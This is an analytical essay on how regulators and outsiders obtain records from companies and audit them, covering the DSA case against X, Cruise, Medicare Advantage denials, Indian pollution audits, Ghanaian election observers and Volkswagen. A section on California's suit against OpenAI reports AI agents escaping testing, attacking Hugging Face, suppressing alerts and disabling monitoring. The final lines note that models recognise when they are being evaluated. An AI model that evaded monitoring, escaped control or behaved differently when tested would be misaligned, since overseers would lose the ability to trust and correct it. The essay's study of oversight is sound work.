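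In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, which concerned researchers' access to public data, X's paid "verified" badges and its archive of advertisements. The full reasoning became public only because Republicans on a US congressional committee subpoenaed the decision and published an inconsistently redacted copy, calling it proof of European censorship. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, notes that the Commission generally does not disclose the evidence it collects. So a regulator that obtains records from a company can also keep them from outsiders.

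The decision is more about access to public posts than censorship. Marsh and Seiling point out that X was already selling equivalent access to anyone who paid at least $5,000 a month.

X approved just under 5 per cent of researchers' requests, according to *Digital Services Act*, a German analysis of the decision published on netzpolitik.org. It refused researchers unless they could prove beyond doubt that they would use the data only to study systemic risks. The Commission replied that researchers need not prove that the data could serve no other purpose. X's reasons for refusing are stronger evidence that it unduly restricted access than the low approval rate, which could simply mean that many applicants did not qualify.

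It also rejected charging for access and requiring researchers to be based in the EU, and treated processing times of more than two months as an undue delay. Qualified researchers may scrape public data without asking first, and a platform cannot impose a blanket ban on it. They can use a scraped copy to check the data that the platform supplies.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply. Samuel (2026) writes in *X's Data Access Remedies* that X promised free access in generous volumes, faster vetting and terms that no longer prohibit eligible researchers from scraping. According to Dawn.fi's *X taipui EU:n ehtoihin sakkojen jälkeen* (2026), X must also repair its advertisement archive, where a search could take 200 seconds and the results came in a separate spreadsheet.

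X has six months, until about January 2027, to carry out the plan and report to the Commission. Samuel doubts that the change will last, and suggests that X may only want to avoid daily penalties. He cites a tracker to which researchers send their correspondence with platforms, where none of the X applicants had received direct access. People with bad experiences are more likely to contribute, so the tracker cannot show how often X grants access overall, but new applications sent to it will show whether X's answers change. Musk has also gone to court to overturn the fine, and the US government has said it will join him, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

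### Cruise: a report that left out the dragging

An operator can answer on time and still leave out the most important fact. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a company General Motors controlled. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met several public agencies the next day and played them video from the car. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported that the staff did not mention the dragging and had intended the video to show what happened. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by then. A bad internet connection probably kept officials in some of the meetings from seeing the whole video clearly. The firm severely criticised Cruise's leadership but concluded that the evidence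 did not establish an intent to mislead.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that the footage it saw ended at the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. It asked Cruise for the complete video, received it on 13 October and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise maintained that it had played the full video at the first meeting. The officials had watched on a shared screen and kept no copy that day, so there was no file to settle the disagreement.

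Accounts of what the DMV saw still conflict, but Cruise has admitted to submitting a false written report. Federal rules required the company to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and its early reports omitted the dragging. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the agency a $1.5 million penalty. In November, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and accepted a $500,000 fine.

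The DMV might have kept relying on the shorter version if the agencies had not talked to each other. A regulator can protect itself by asking for the original file before a meeting and by comparing the accounts the operator has given different agencies.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California accuses OpenAI of giving partial answers about its escaped agents. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

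The state argues that this created a public nuisance and broke its law against unfair and fraudulent business practices. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the alleged practices.

No court has tested these allegations, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents attacked Hugging Face, but the court has to decide whether its safeguards were unlawfully weak or its public statements deceptive. The attorney general's office also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. Without knowing what counted as losing control, outsiders cannot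 tell how many of the incidents were break-ins and how many were minor.

Bonta had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. Its spokesman said it would keep sharing information with the attorney general.

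If the case goes ahead, California can demand relevant documents from OpenAI, question employees under oath and subpoena companies that are not party to the case. The most useful records would probably include:

- the logs and definitions behind the 80 incidents
- messages among staff after the alert of 27 June, when they let the test continue
- a list of the outside sites that the agents contacted
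- matching records at Hugging Face, Modal and other affected services

If the state had the list of sites, it could compare it with the wiki edits and other traces found on the open web, which researchers could not do. But some records may not exist. The Associated Press reports that the complaint cites an October disclosure by OpenAI that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If they did so during an incident, the logs could be missing records that a court order could not recover.

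OpenAI can withhold confidential legal advice and may try to withhold some of the work its lawyers commissioned after the attack. It can also ask the judge to restrict who sees trade secrets or security details. The public would then see mainly what the parties file in open court, and a settlement could end the case before they file much. Still, a judge can examine a disputed redaction and penalise a party that destroys evidence, which nobody could do for the researchers who found the wiki.

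### Privacy, secrecy and security against access

Some refusals to share records are justified. In the Cambridge Analytica affair, an academic used access that Facebook offered to app developers to collect data on up to 87 million users through a personality quiz, and passed data to a political consultancy. Most of those users had never taken the quiz. Benefit files contain medical and family details that could do more harm than a list of page likes, and people can often be identified even after their names are removed.

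The privacy argument is much weaker when someone asks for her own file, or when a researcher asks for error rates by district. The trade secrecy argument also depends on what is requested, since nobody needs the agency's source code to see that one wage appears twice. Security can justify a delay, because a log of a successful break-in may show others how to repeat it, but this argument becomes weaker once the affected companies have fixed the flaw.

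A *secure room* lets researchers work with confidential records without taking them away. It may be a physical room or a locked-down computer system. Researchers run their analysis inside, and staff check the results for personal data before releasing them. This protects confidentiality fairly well but doesn't show whether the records are complete. Facebook gave academics a dataset that lacked about half of its American users. A secure room would not have prevented this, because Facebook had prepared the data.

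If the room holds individual records, researchers can test whether any users are missing from it. They could ask volunteers to download their own data from the platform, then check whether the room contains those volunteers' records. If the operator had left out half of all users, the chance of finding all of ten randomly chosen volunteers would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. A small missing group is harder to detect unless some of the volunteers belong to it. The test also fails if the operator learns the volunteers' names in advance, so it is better for a regulator or university to run the room.

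Vetting keeps out people who want to sell the data, but it becomes an obstacle when the operator does it, since the operator gains from refusing its critics, as the X case suggests. Under Article 40(4), a national regulator decides who gets access. The platform then has 15 days to request changes if access would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness, and it must propose another way to provide the data. This is fairer, but applicants must belong to a research organisation, so a local reporter or a housing charity would need a university partner.

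Other outsiders need no data from the operator because they test the system themselves, for example by submitting pairs of job applications that differ only in the name. They need protection from prosecution, lawsuits and the loss of their accounts. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, which it defined as testing for flaws in a way designed to avoid harm. The policy does not stop a company from suing or closing an account. Because it covers only security flaws, someone who tests a hiring tool for discrimination can't safely rely on it.

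Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. A company can withdraw its promise or interpret it narrowly, so a law would be more dependable. The law would need firm conditions, because anyone who breaks into a system can claim good motives afterwards. It could reasonably require researchers to collect no more personal data than the test needs, damage nothing, and give the operator time to fix a dangerous flaw before they publish it. A test with invented job applicants exposes nobody's data and opens no security hole, so there is little reason to make the researcher wait.

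## What independent appeal bodies find, and what appeals leave unseen

A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment can appeal without seeing the insurer's software or statistics. In some systems, the appeal eventually reaches a reviewer whom the insurer neither chooses nor pays. One such system is Medicare Advantage, which has more than 35 million members. It is the private version of Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for people over 65. Insurers run the plans under contract with the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency responsible for Medicare. Almost all members need *prior authorization* for some services, meaning the insurer must agree to cover the treatment before it starts.

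### One request and three reviews

Suppose an 82-year-old man is in hospital with a broken hip. His doctor wants to send him to a skilled nursing facility, and the hospital asks his insurer to authorise the stay. Medicare covers it only if he needs skilled care every day and cannot practically get it elsewhere. His chart includes a note that he fell twice on the way to the bathroom, but the hospital forgets to send that page. The insurer concludes that he could manage at home with visits from a physiotherapist, and denies the request.

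| Stage | Who decides | Who pays them | What they can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | A doctor or other health professional | The insurer or its contractor | What the hospital sent |
| Reconsideration | A doctor who took no part in the first decision | The insurer or its contractor | The same file, plus anything the patient or his doctor adds |
| Independent review | Reviewers at C2C Innovative Solutions | CMS | The case file from the insurer, plus anything the patient or his doctor adds |

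Many insurers hand the first decision to a contractor. The largest such contractor is naviHealth, which belongs to UnitedHealth Group and also works for other insurers. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physiotherapists, who may approve a request but not deny it. They pass doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who can either approve or deny the request.

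The reconsideration is an internal review. If the hospital sends the missing page, the insurer will probably reverse its decision. If nobody notices the page is missing, a second doctor reads the same incomplete file and is likely to repeat the mistake.

An insurer that upholds any part of its denial must send the case file to the independent reviewer (CMS, *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)*). The patient does not have to ask for this review, so the insurer cannot avoid it by discouraging him from appealing further. CMS awards the review contract, and in February 2026 it chose C2C, which took over new cases from another company, MAXIMUS, on 1 May (Smith, 2026, *Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE) Contract Award and Transition Notification*).

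C2C is independent of the insurer, but its reviewers start from a file that the insurer put together. The hospital still has the full chart, and the reviewers will learn about the falls only if someone adds the page. The patient's family can ask C2C for a copy of the file and check what is in it. If the patient loses again, he has three more levels of appeal, starting with a hearing before a judge.

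### Insurers reverse most of the denials that patients appeal

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, gives the broadest figures for the two internal stages. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7 per cent. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those, or about 380,000. About 3.6 million denials were never appealed.

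The inspector general of the US health department examined requests for post-hospital care that 19 insurers handled in June 2024.

| Care requested | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals in which the insurer reversed itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reports that individual insurers' denial rates for nursing-facility requests ranged from 0.4 to 23 per cent. NaviHealth processed half of these requests and denied 14 per cent of them, while insurers denied 11 per cent of those they processed themselves. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 per cent of its appealed nursing-facility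 denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

The insurers made all of these reversals themselves, not the independent reviewer. An older inspector general's report covered both stages. According to the American Hospital Association's summary (AHA, 2018), insurers overturned 75 per cent of their own appealed denials between 2014 and 2016, and independent reviewers then overturned more. The insurers had therefore upheld some denials of care that an outside reviewer thought the plan should cover.

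A low reversal rate at the independent stage would not show that the first decisions were sound. The Commonwealth Fund notes that one measure in CMS's star ratings depends on how often the independent reviewer upholds a plan's denials. An insurer that expects to lose can protect its rating by reversing the denial at reconsideration. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests this as one possible reason for the 95 per cent. If it is right, the independent reviewer sees mainly the denials that insurers feel confident about, and the prospect of outside review has much of its effect before any case gets there.

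### Between 8 and 98 per cent

The 95 per cent overturn rate doesn't show that 95 per cent of all denials were wrong, because it covers only the denials that someone appealed, and those are not a random selection. A doctor may appeal only the cases she expects to win, in which case the denials she doesn't appeal are more often right than the ones she does. Some wrong denials may also go unappealed because the patients are too ill. Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, pointed out in *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026) that older people with cognitive decline find it especially hard to appeal.

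Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, patients appeal 1,000, and the insurer reverses 800. Even if every reversal is counted as an error and each of the 200 upheld denials as correct, the appeals don't show how many of the other 9,000 denials were wrong.

- If all 9,000 unappealed denials were right, 800 of the 10,000 were wrong, or 8 per cent.
- If all 9,000 were wrong, the total is 9,800, or 98 per cent.

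If a is the share of denials that patients appeal and v is the share of those appeals they win, the share of all denials that were wrong lies between av and av + (1 − a). This range is 1 − a wide, which is the share of denials that nobody appealed, so changing the overturn rate v shifts the range without narrowing it.

The error rate for the nursing-facility denials in the inspector general's sample is between 17 and 99 per cent, and the rate for long-term care hospital denials is between 13 and 77 per cent. The minimum error rates differ by only four points, much less than the overturn rates of 95 and 36 per cent would suggest, because patients appealed twice as large a share of the hospital denials.

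Reviewing a random sample of the unappealed cases would quickly narrow the range. Suppose independent doctors check 400 of the 9,000 and find that 60 of the denials, or 15 per cent, were wrong. The true share among the 9,000 is then probably between 11.5 and 18.5 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval), or about 1,035 to 1,665 people. Adding the 800 reversals gives 1,835 to 2,465 wrong denials. The insurer's error rate is therefore about 18 to 25 per cent, a range of about six percentage points instead of 90.

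The doctors would have to get each patient's chart from the hospital, since the insurer's file might be missing a relevant page. They would also disagree about some patients, so it would help if two of them judged each case separately.

The figure could be higher than 15 per cent. When Michigan's unemployment agency re-examined fraud findings that nobody had appealed, it reversed 70 per cent of them.

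### Did the insurer change its mind, or did the hospital send more paperwork?

Insurers dispute the calculation's other assumption, that each reversal exposes an error. AHIP, their trade association, told Connole that the inspector general had not separated denials on medical grounds from those for administrative reasons, such as a missing document or a facility outside the plan's network. It said reversals often follow when a doctor's office supplies information missing from the original request. If such information explained half of the 800 reversals in the example, the range would be 4 to 94 per cent.

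Missing paperwork is a plausible explanation, and KFF raises it too. Even LeadingAge, which represents non-profit care providers and is critical of the insurers, wants CMS to standardise requests so that providers can more easily include all the documents at the start. But insurers' reversal rates were 95 per cent for nursing facilities and 36 per cent for long-term care hospitals, and missing paperwork would have to matter far more for nursing facilities to explain that gap. In the companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, HHS OIG also found that reversal rates for inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 14 to 86 per cent between insurers. Careless hospitals alone are unlikely to produce such a spread, unless some insurers' forms are much harder to complete than others.

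Someone could test the insurers' explanation by taking a random sample of reversed denials and comparing three dated lists of documents for each: those in the hospital's chart, those the hospital sent, and those the insurer had on file when it issued the denial.

| The document that changed the decision | What the reversal suggests |
|---|---|
| The insurer already had it, or there was none | The insurer misjudged the file at first, or gave in for another reason, such as its star rating |
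| It was in the chart, but the hospital had not sent it | The hospital slipped up, or the insurer had not made clear what it needed |
| It did not exist yet | The denial may have been right at the time |

Yaver proposes the easier step of making insurers give a reason for each reversal. That would help, but insurers would be explaining their own mistakes, so the dated lists would still be useful for checking those reasons.

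Missing paperwork can also delay a patient's care. KFF reports that an initial denial delayed care by five to six days on average, and the insurer could sometimes have avoided this by phoning the hospital.

Insurers add that the figures are old. The president of Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for Medicare Advantage, told MedCity News (2026) that health plans had dropped about 6.5 million prior authorizations since 2024, including more than 15 per cent of those in Medicare Advantage. The cuts spare many patients the process but do not show whether insurers now judge the remaining requests more accurately.

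### What is known about nH Predict

NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility by comparing the patient with similar earlier patients. In November 2023 the families of former patients sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it had used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement to cut off care. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth stopped paying after about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

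UnitedHealth denies the central allegation, saying that only doctors refuse coverage and that they do not rely on nH Predict. It says care coordinators use the estimates to plan a patient's discharge and to help decide when to review whether the patient still qualifies. So the tool can influence when a case comes up for a possible denial, even if the doctor who decides never looks at the estimate.

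No court has ruled on who is right. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims proceed, which depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires the company to disclose documents about how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors. UnitedHealth must also hand over records of its internal AI review board, but not the tool's source code or underlying data.

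The same order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using the contractor naviHealth and the nH Predict software in 2019. Because UnitedHealth introduced the two together, we can't tell from the increase which of them caused it. The court allowed the plaintiffs to obtain policy documents going back to 2017 so they can compare practices before and after the change.

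How much freedom the coordinators had is also disputed. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* describes internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days. Staff could be disciplined for missing it. Such a target would give coordinators a strong incentive to follow the software, whatever the official policy was. The court ordered UnitedHealth to produce the coordinators' performance and disciplinary records, which could show whether managers enforced the target.

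The "90 per cent error rate" often quoted for nH Predict is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, which traces the figure to the lawsuit. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. With those figures, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 per cent, so the 90 per cent figure does not measure nH Predict's accuracy.

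The inspector general's 97 per cent figure for naviHealth covers requests for admission to a nursing facility in June 2024. UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for such requests in May 2023. The dispute is over the tool's role in deciding how long patients stay, and the report did not cover requests to continue a stay. LeadingAge says facilities submit an average of two to four such requests per patient.

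In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), filed in August, the families argue that members paid too much for insurance because UnitedHealth used software in place of the review it had promised. The court had not yet decided whether the families could sue on behalf of all affected members. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit. A separate suit accuses Cigna of letting doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second.

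### How a reversal could reach the next patient

When the insurer gives in, the man with the broken hip gets his place in the nursing facility. If a bad rule caused the denial, such as one that treats anyone who can walk 50 metres as fit to go home, the insurer can keep applying it to other patients. Australia's welfare department did much the same when it accepted individual tribunal rulings against Robodebt but kept averaging incomes.

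Insurers have been reversing most of their appealed denials for at least a decade. The overturn rate was 75 per cent in 2014–16, including payment disputes, and above 80 per cent in every year from 2019 to 2024. The rate could stay high even if first decisions improved, since people may appeal mainly the denials they expect to overturn, but these figures show no sign that insurers have learned much from the cases they lose.

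Since 2026, insurers have had to publish how many prior authorization requests they approve, deny and approve after appeal. One such table, Select Health's *2025 MEDICARE-H1994 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics*, lists 2,461 non-urgent denials, 152 appeals and 147 reversals for 2025. The table combines all medical services, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the 147 reversed denials were for scans or wheelchairs, or whether a single rule caused most of them.

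CMS also lacks denial data for specific services, as it acknowledged in its reply to comments on a planned data collection. It is testing a more detailed collection this year and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027, but KFF thinks the data won't be available for several years. The inspector general wants CMS to collect data on individual requests, including which contractor handled each one. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, and an update is due on 7 December 2026.

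C2C's website links to a CMS database of the independent reviewer's decisions. Insurers could use it to find rules that keep failing, and patients' advisers could cite earlier decisions in similar cases. But the database can only cover the small share of denials that reach the reviewer, so insurers would also have to publish the reasons for their own reversals.

Some members of Congress want to penalise insurers whose denials are overturned on appeal too often. This would give insurers a reason to make better first decisions, but they could also lower their overturn rate by upholding more of their own denials. The automatic independent review limits that tactic, provided the penalty also counts reversals at that stage.

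A more direct remedy would be to require an insurer that keeps losing appeals over the same rule to change the rule and reopen the other cases it decided under it, including those nobody appealed. The insurer would have to act within days, because a patient who has already gone home can get his money back months later but can no longer use the nursing care.

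## How appointment, payment and presence affect auditors and observers

C2C's reviewers have little reason to please an insurer, because CMS appoints and pays them. Most auditors have more reason to please the company they examine, because it chooses them, pays them and decides whether to hire them again. An auditor who writes a critical report can lose the client. To keep the client, she can accept a doubtful explanation or test fewer cases without lying outright.

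The usual example is Enron, a US energy company that collapsed in December 2001. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other work outside the audit. Andersen had approved accounts that hid large debts. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, argue that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. That motive is plausible, but one scandal can't show how much of an auditor's leniency comes from the fee and how much from poor judgement.

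Most credit rating agencies charge the companies they rate, but a few charge investors instead. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by one agency of each type. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the rated companies seemed to have more business at stake.

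A company can fund an audit of its own product and still call it "third-party". According to *Who Audits the Auditors?*, pymetrics, which sells software for screening job applicants, promoted a study of its product as a third-party audit, although it had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Many researchers objected in an open letter. The study's methods and results were published, however, so readers could judge the work themselves.

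### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should appoint and pay auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, those with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The auditor visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases. Originally, the factory hired and paid the auditor.

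There were already rules against abuse. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but properly auditing a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

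The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a new scheme and left 240 under the old one. The new scheme had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
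- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely her readings matched the repeat readings.

The most accurate half of auditors then earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept average pay at 45,000. The researchers raised the money for the fund, so the experiment did not test whether factories would pay into one.

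Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The approximate results for all pollutants follow.

| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Assigned auditor, central payment |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the legal limit | 85% | 67% |
| Repeat readings within the legal limit | 56% | 62% |
| Excess in the auditors' reports | 29 points | 5 points |

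The new scheme cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent.

Under the old system, auditors measuring soot and dust from boilers apparently wrote down figures that were low enough to pass but high enough to be believable. Of their readings, 73 per cent fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, and 7 per cent were over it. If factories had been running their equipment to stay just within the law, the repeat readings would have clustered in the same range, but only 19 per cent fell there and 59 per cent were over the limit.

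Factories in both groups knew the date of the auditor's visit in advance, so a factory could have run cleaner that day and made an honest auditor's reading too low. Since both groups had this opportunity, it is unlikely to explain why the auditors' reports were so much more accurate in one group.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups. Over the two years, the same firm's readings were on average 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories in the new scheme than at factories in the other group, so the scheme did not simply attract more honest firms. A further comparison, which subtracted the repeat reading from each of the firm's own readings, pointed the same way but was too imprecise to rule out chance.

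### Emissions fell, mostly at the dirtiest factories

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at factories in both groups, including those that had never submitted an audit. Average pollution was lower in the new scheme by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the readings vary. The fall was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

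The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions and could cut a lot while still exceeding the limit. For one common measure of organic waste in water, the limit was 30 milligrams per litre and the standard deviation was 203. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the limit itself.

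The regulator's penalties help explain which factories responded. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of its actions. It did so in under 10 per cent when pollution was below one and a half times the limit, so a mildly polluting factory had little to fear from an accurate audit.

A few extremely high readings at factories under the old system made the average reduction in pollution look larger. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings lowered the estimated reduction from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers thought the high readings were genuine because those factories had a history of violations. They estimated costs of about $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300, but called these figures tentative and counted only part of the cost of reducing pollution.

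### Which part of the scheme made the difference

The experiment compared the old system with a package that introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks at the same time, so the results can't show how well any of them would work alone. There were too few factories to test each part separately.

Incentive pay began a year later. Reported pollution in the new scheme had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, with no similar jump under the old system. The bonuses probably made auditors more accurate. But the researchers did not randomly keep some auditors on flat pay, so another change at the same factories at that time could have caused the jump.

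The evidence that the repeat checks mattered is weaker. Late in the experiment, auditors reported more accurately at factories under the old system if a college had recently rechecked one of their other readings there. They may have realised that these factories were not exempt from checks after all.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another, and simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose a factory offers an auditor a bribe b for a false report, and she also expects future contracts worth F if she keeps the factory happy. A repeat check has a chance c of exposing her, which would cost her L in lost work. If she cares only about money, lying pays when

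b + F > cL

Suppose a factory offers its auditor a bribe of 10,000 rupees, her future contracts with it (F) are worth 50,000, and the chance of exposure (c) is 20 per cent. Exposure would have to cost her more than 300,000 rupees for her to be financially better off refusing the bribe. Random assignment removes F, because the factory no longer decides whether she returns, and lowers that threshold to 50,000 rupees. But if nobody checks her work, c is zero, and she can take the bribe safely however she was appointed. Her fee also has to cover the cost of the measurements, or she may invent readings even without a bribe.

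### Election observers in Ghana

Political parties do not choose or pay independent election observers, but they can see where the observers are, so party workers who want to cheat can do so somewhere else. Two field experiments in Ghana measured how often this happened.

Ghana's Electoral Commission expected to register 800,000 new voters in August 2008 but registered nearly two million. Some people had registered again after losing their voter cards. But political parties also had a reason to add false names, since stuffing a ballot box looks less suspicious when the register is long enough to account for the extra votes.

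For *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?* (2012), Ichino and Schündeln worked with a coalition of Ghanaian civic groups to send observers to registration centres. They randomly chose 13 constituencies to receive observers and 26 to receive none. Within the 13, observers went to 77 randomly chosen electoral areas (subdivisions of constituencies) out of 276. They arrived unannounced and stayed for an hour or two on the first visit and up to a full day on later visits.

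The constituencies without observers were necessary because comparing neighbouring areas can be misleading. Suppose two centres would each have 100 false registrations without observers. An observer at one prevents 40, but 30 of those people register at the other. The centres now have 60 and 130, a difference of 70, although the total has fallen by only 10.

The average electoral area had about 26 per cent more registered voters than in 2004. After accounting for observers nearby, growth was 3.5 percentage points lower in areas with an observer than in other areas of the same constituency. Each observer assigned within five kilometres raised an area's growth by about 2.7 points, which suggests that party workers took some of their supporters to a nearby centre. An observed area could have several neighbours or none, so these two figures do not show that most of the irregularities moved.

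Apart from these local effects, growth was about four points lower in constituencies with observers, though this estimate is less certain. Ichino and Schündeln estimate that the 13 constituencies had 4,600 fewer registrations in total than they would have had without observers, so the observers seem to have prevented more irregularities than they displaced.

Registration growth is only indirect evidence of fraud, because most new voters were presumably genuine. Observers might have made officials stricter, which would have reduced legitimate registrations. But when the researchers later surveyed officials, about 60 per cent of those who reported an observer said staff had asked for identification, compared with 56 per cent of those who reported none. Stricter officials also would not explain why registrations rose in neighbouring areas.

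In *Electoral Fraud or Violence*, Asunka, Brierley and colleagues (2016) studied election day in 2012. They sampled 2,310 polling stations in 60 constituencies and randomly assigned observers to 30, 50 or 80 per cent of the sampled stations in each constituency. Each observer stayed at one station from opening until the end of the count. If parties move fraud away from observers, unobserved stations should have more fraud in constituencies where observers are more common.

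The researchers used turnout as an indicator of fraud, since ballot stuffing raises it, and surveyed observers and others at the stations about violence. Observers reduced both fraud and violence at the stations they watched. In party strongholds, the researchers found some evidence that fraud moved to unobserved stations, probably because a dominant party can find cooperative officials almost anywhere. In closely contested constituencies, they found no sign that fraud moved, but strong evidence that violence moved to unobserved stations.

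*Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana*, a summary by the research network EGAP, describes the displacement of fraud as modest overall but very large in party strongholds. Overvoting (more votes than registered voters) rose by 13 per cent in districts with many observers as fraud moved. The summary concludes that observers reduced fraud on balance.

An organisation with several offices could similarly move cases away from an observer. If the adviser from the housing charity sat in one benefits office every week, managers could send the most doubtful debts to another office. She would notice only if she had figures for the other offices, including the number and type of cases they handled before her visits began.

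### Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

Even an honest auditor who visits every site can get the wrong result if the product behaves differently during a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that made them do this. In an official emissions test, a car runs on rollers through a set pattern of speeds while its steering wheel hardly moves. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, the software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It ran the emission controls fully during a test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

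Volkswagen's diesel cars produced clean exhaust in the laboratory, so paying the test laboratory differently would not have exposed their higher emissions on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable equipment to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group. In 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road, so neither the equipment nor normal driving could account for the Volkswagens' results.

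The road tests showed excess pollution but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars in December 2014 to update their software. The California Air Resources Board, the state regulator, tested the cars again and still found high emissions. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars had software to detect tests, after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

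AI models can recognise tests too, as Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025).

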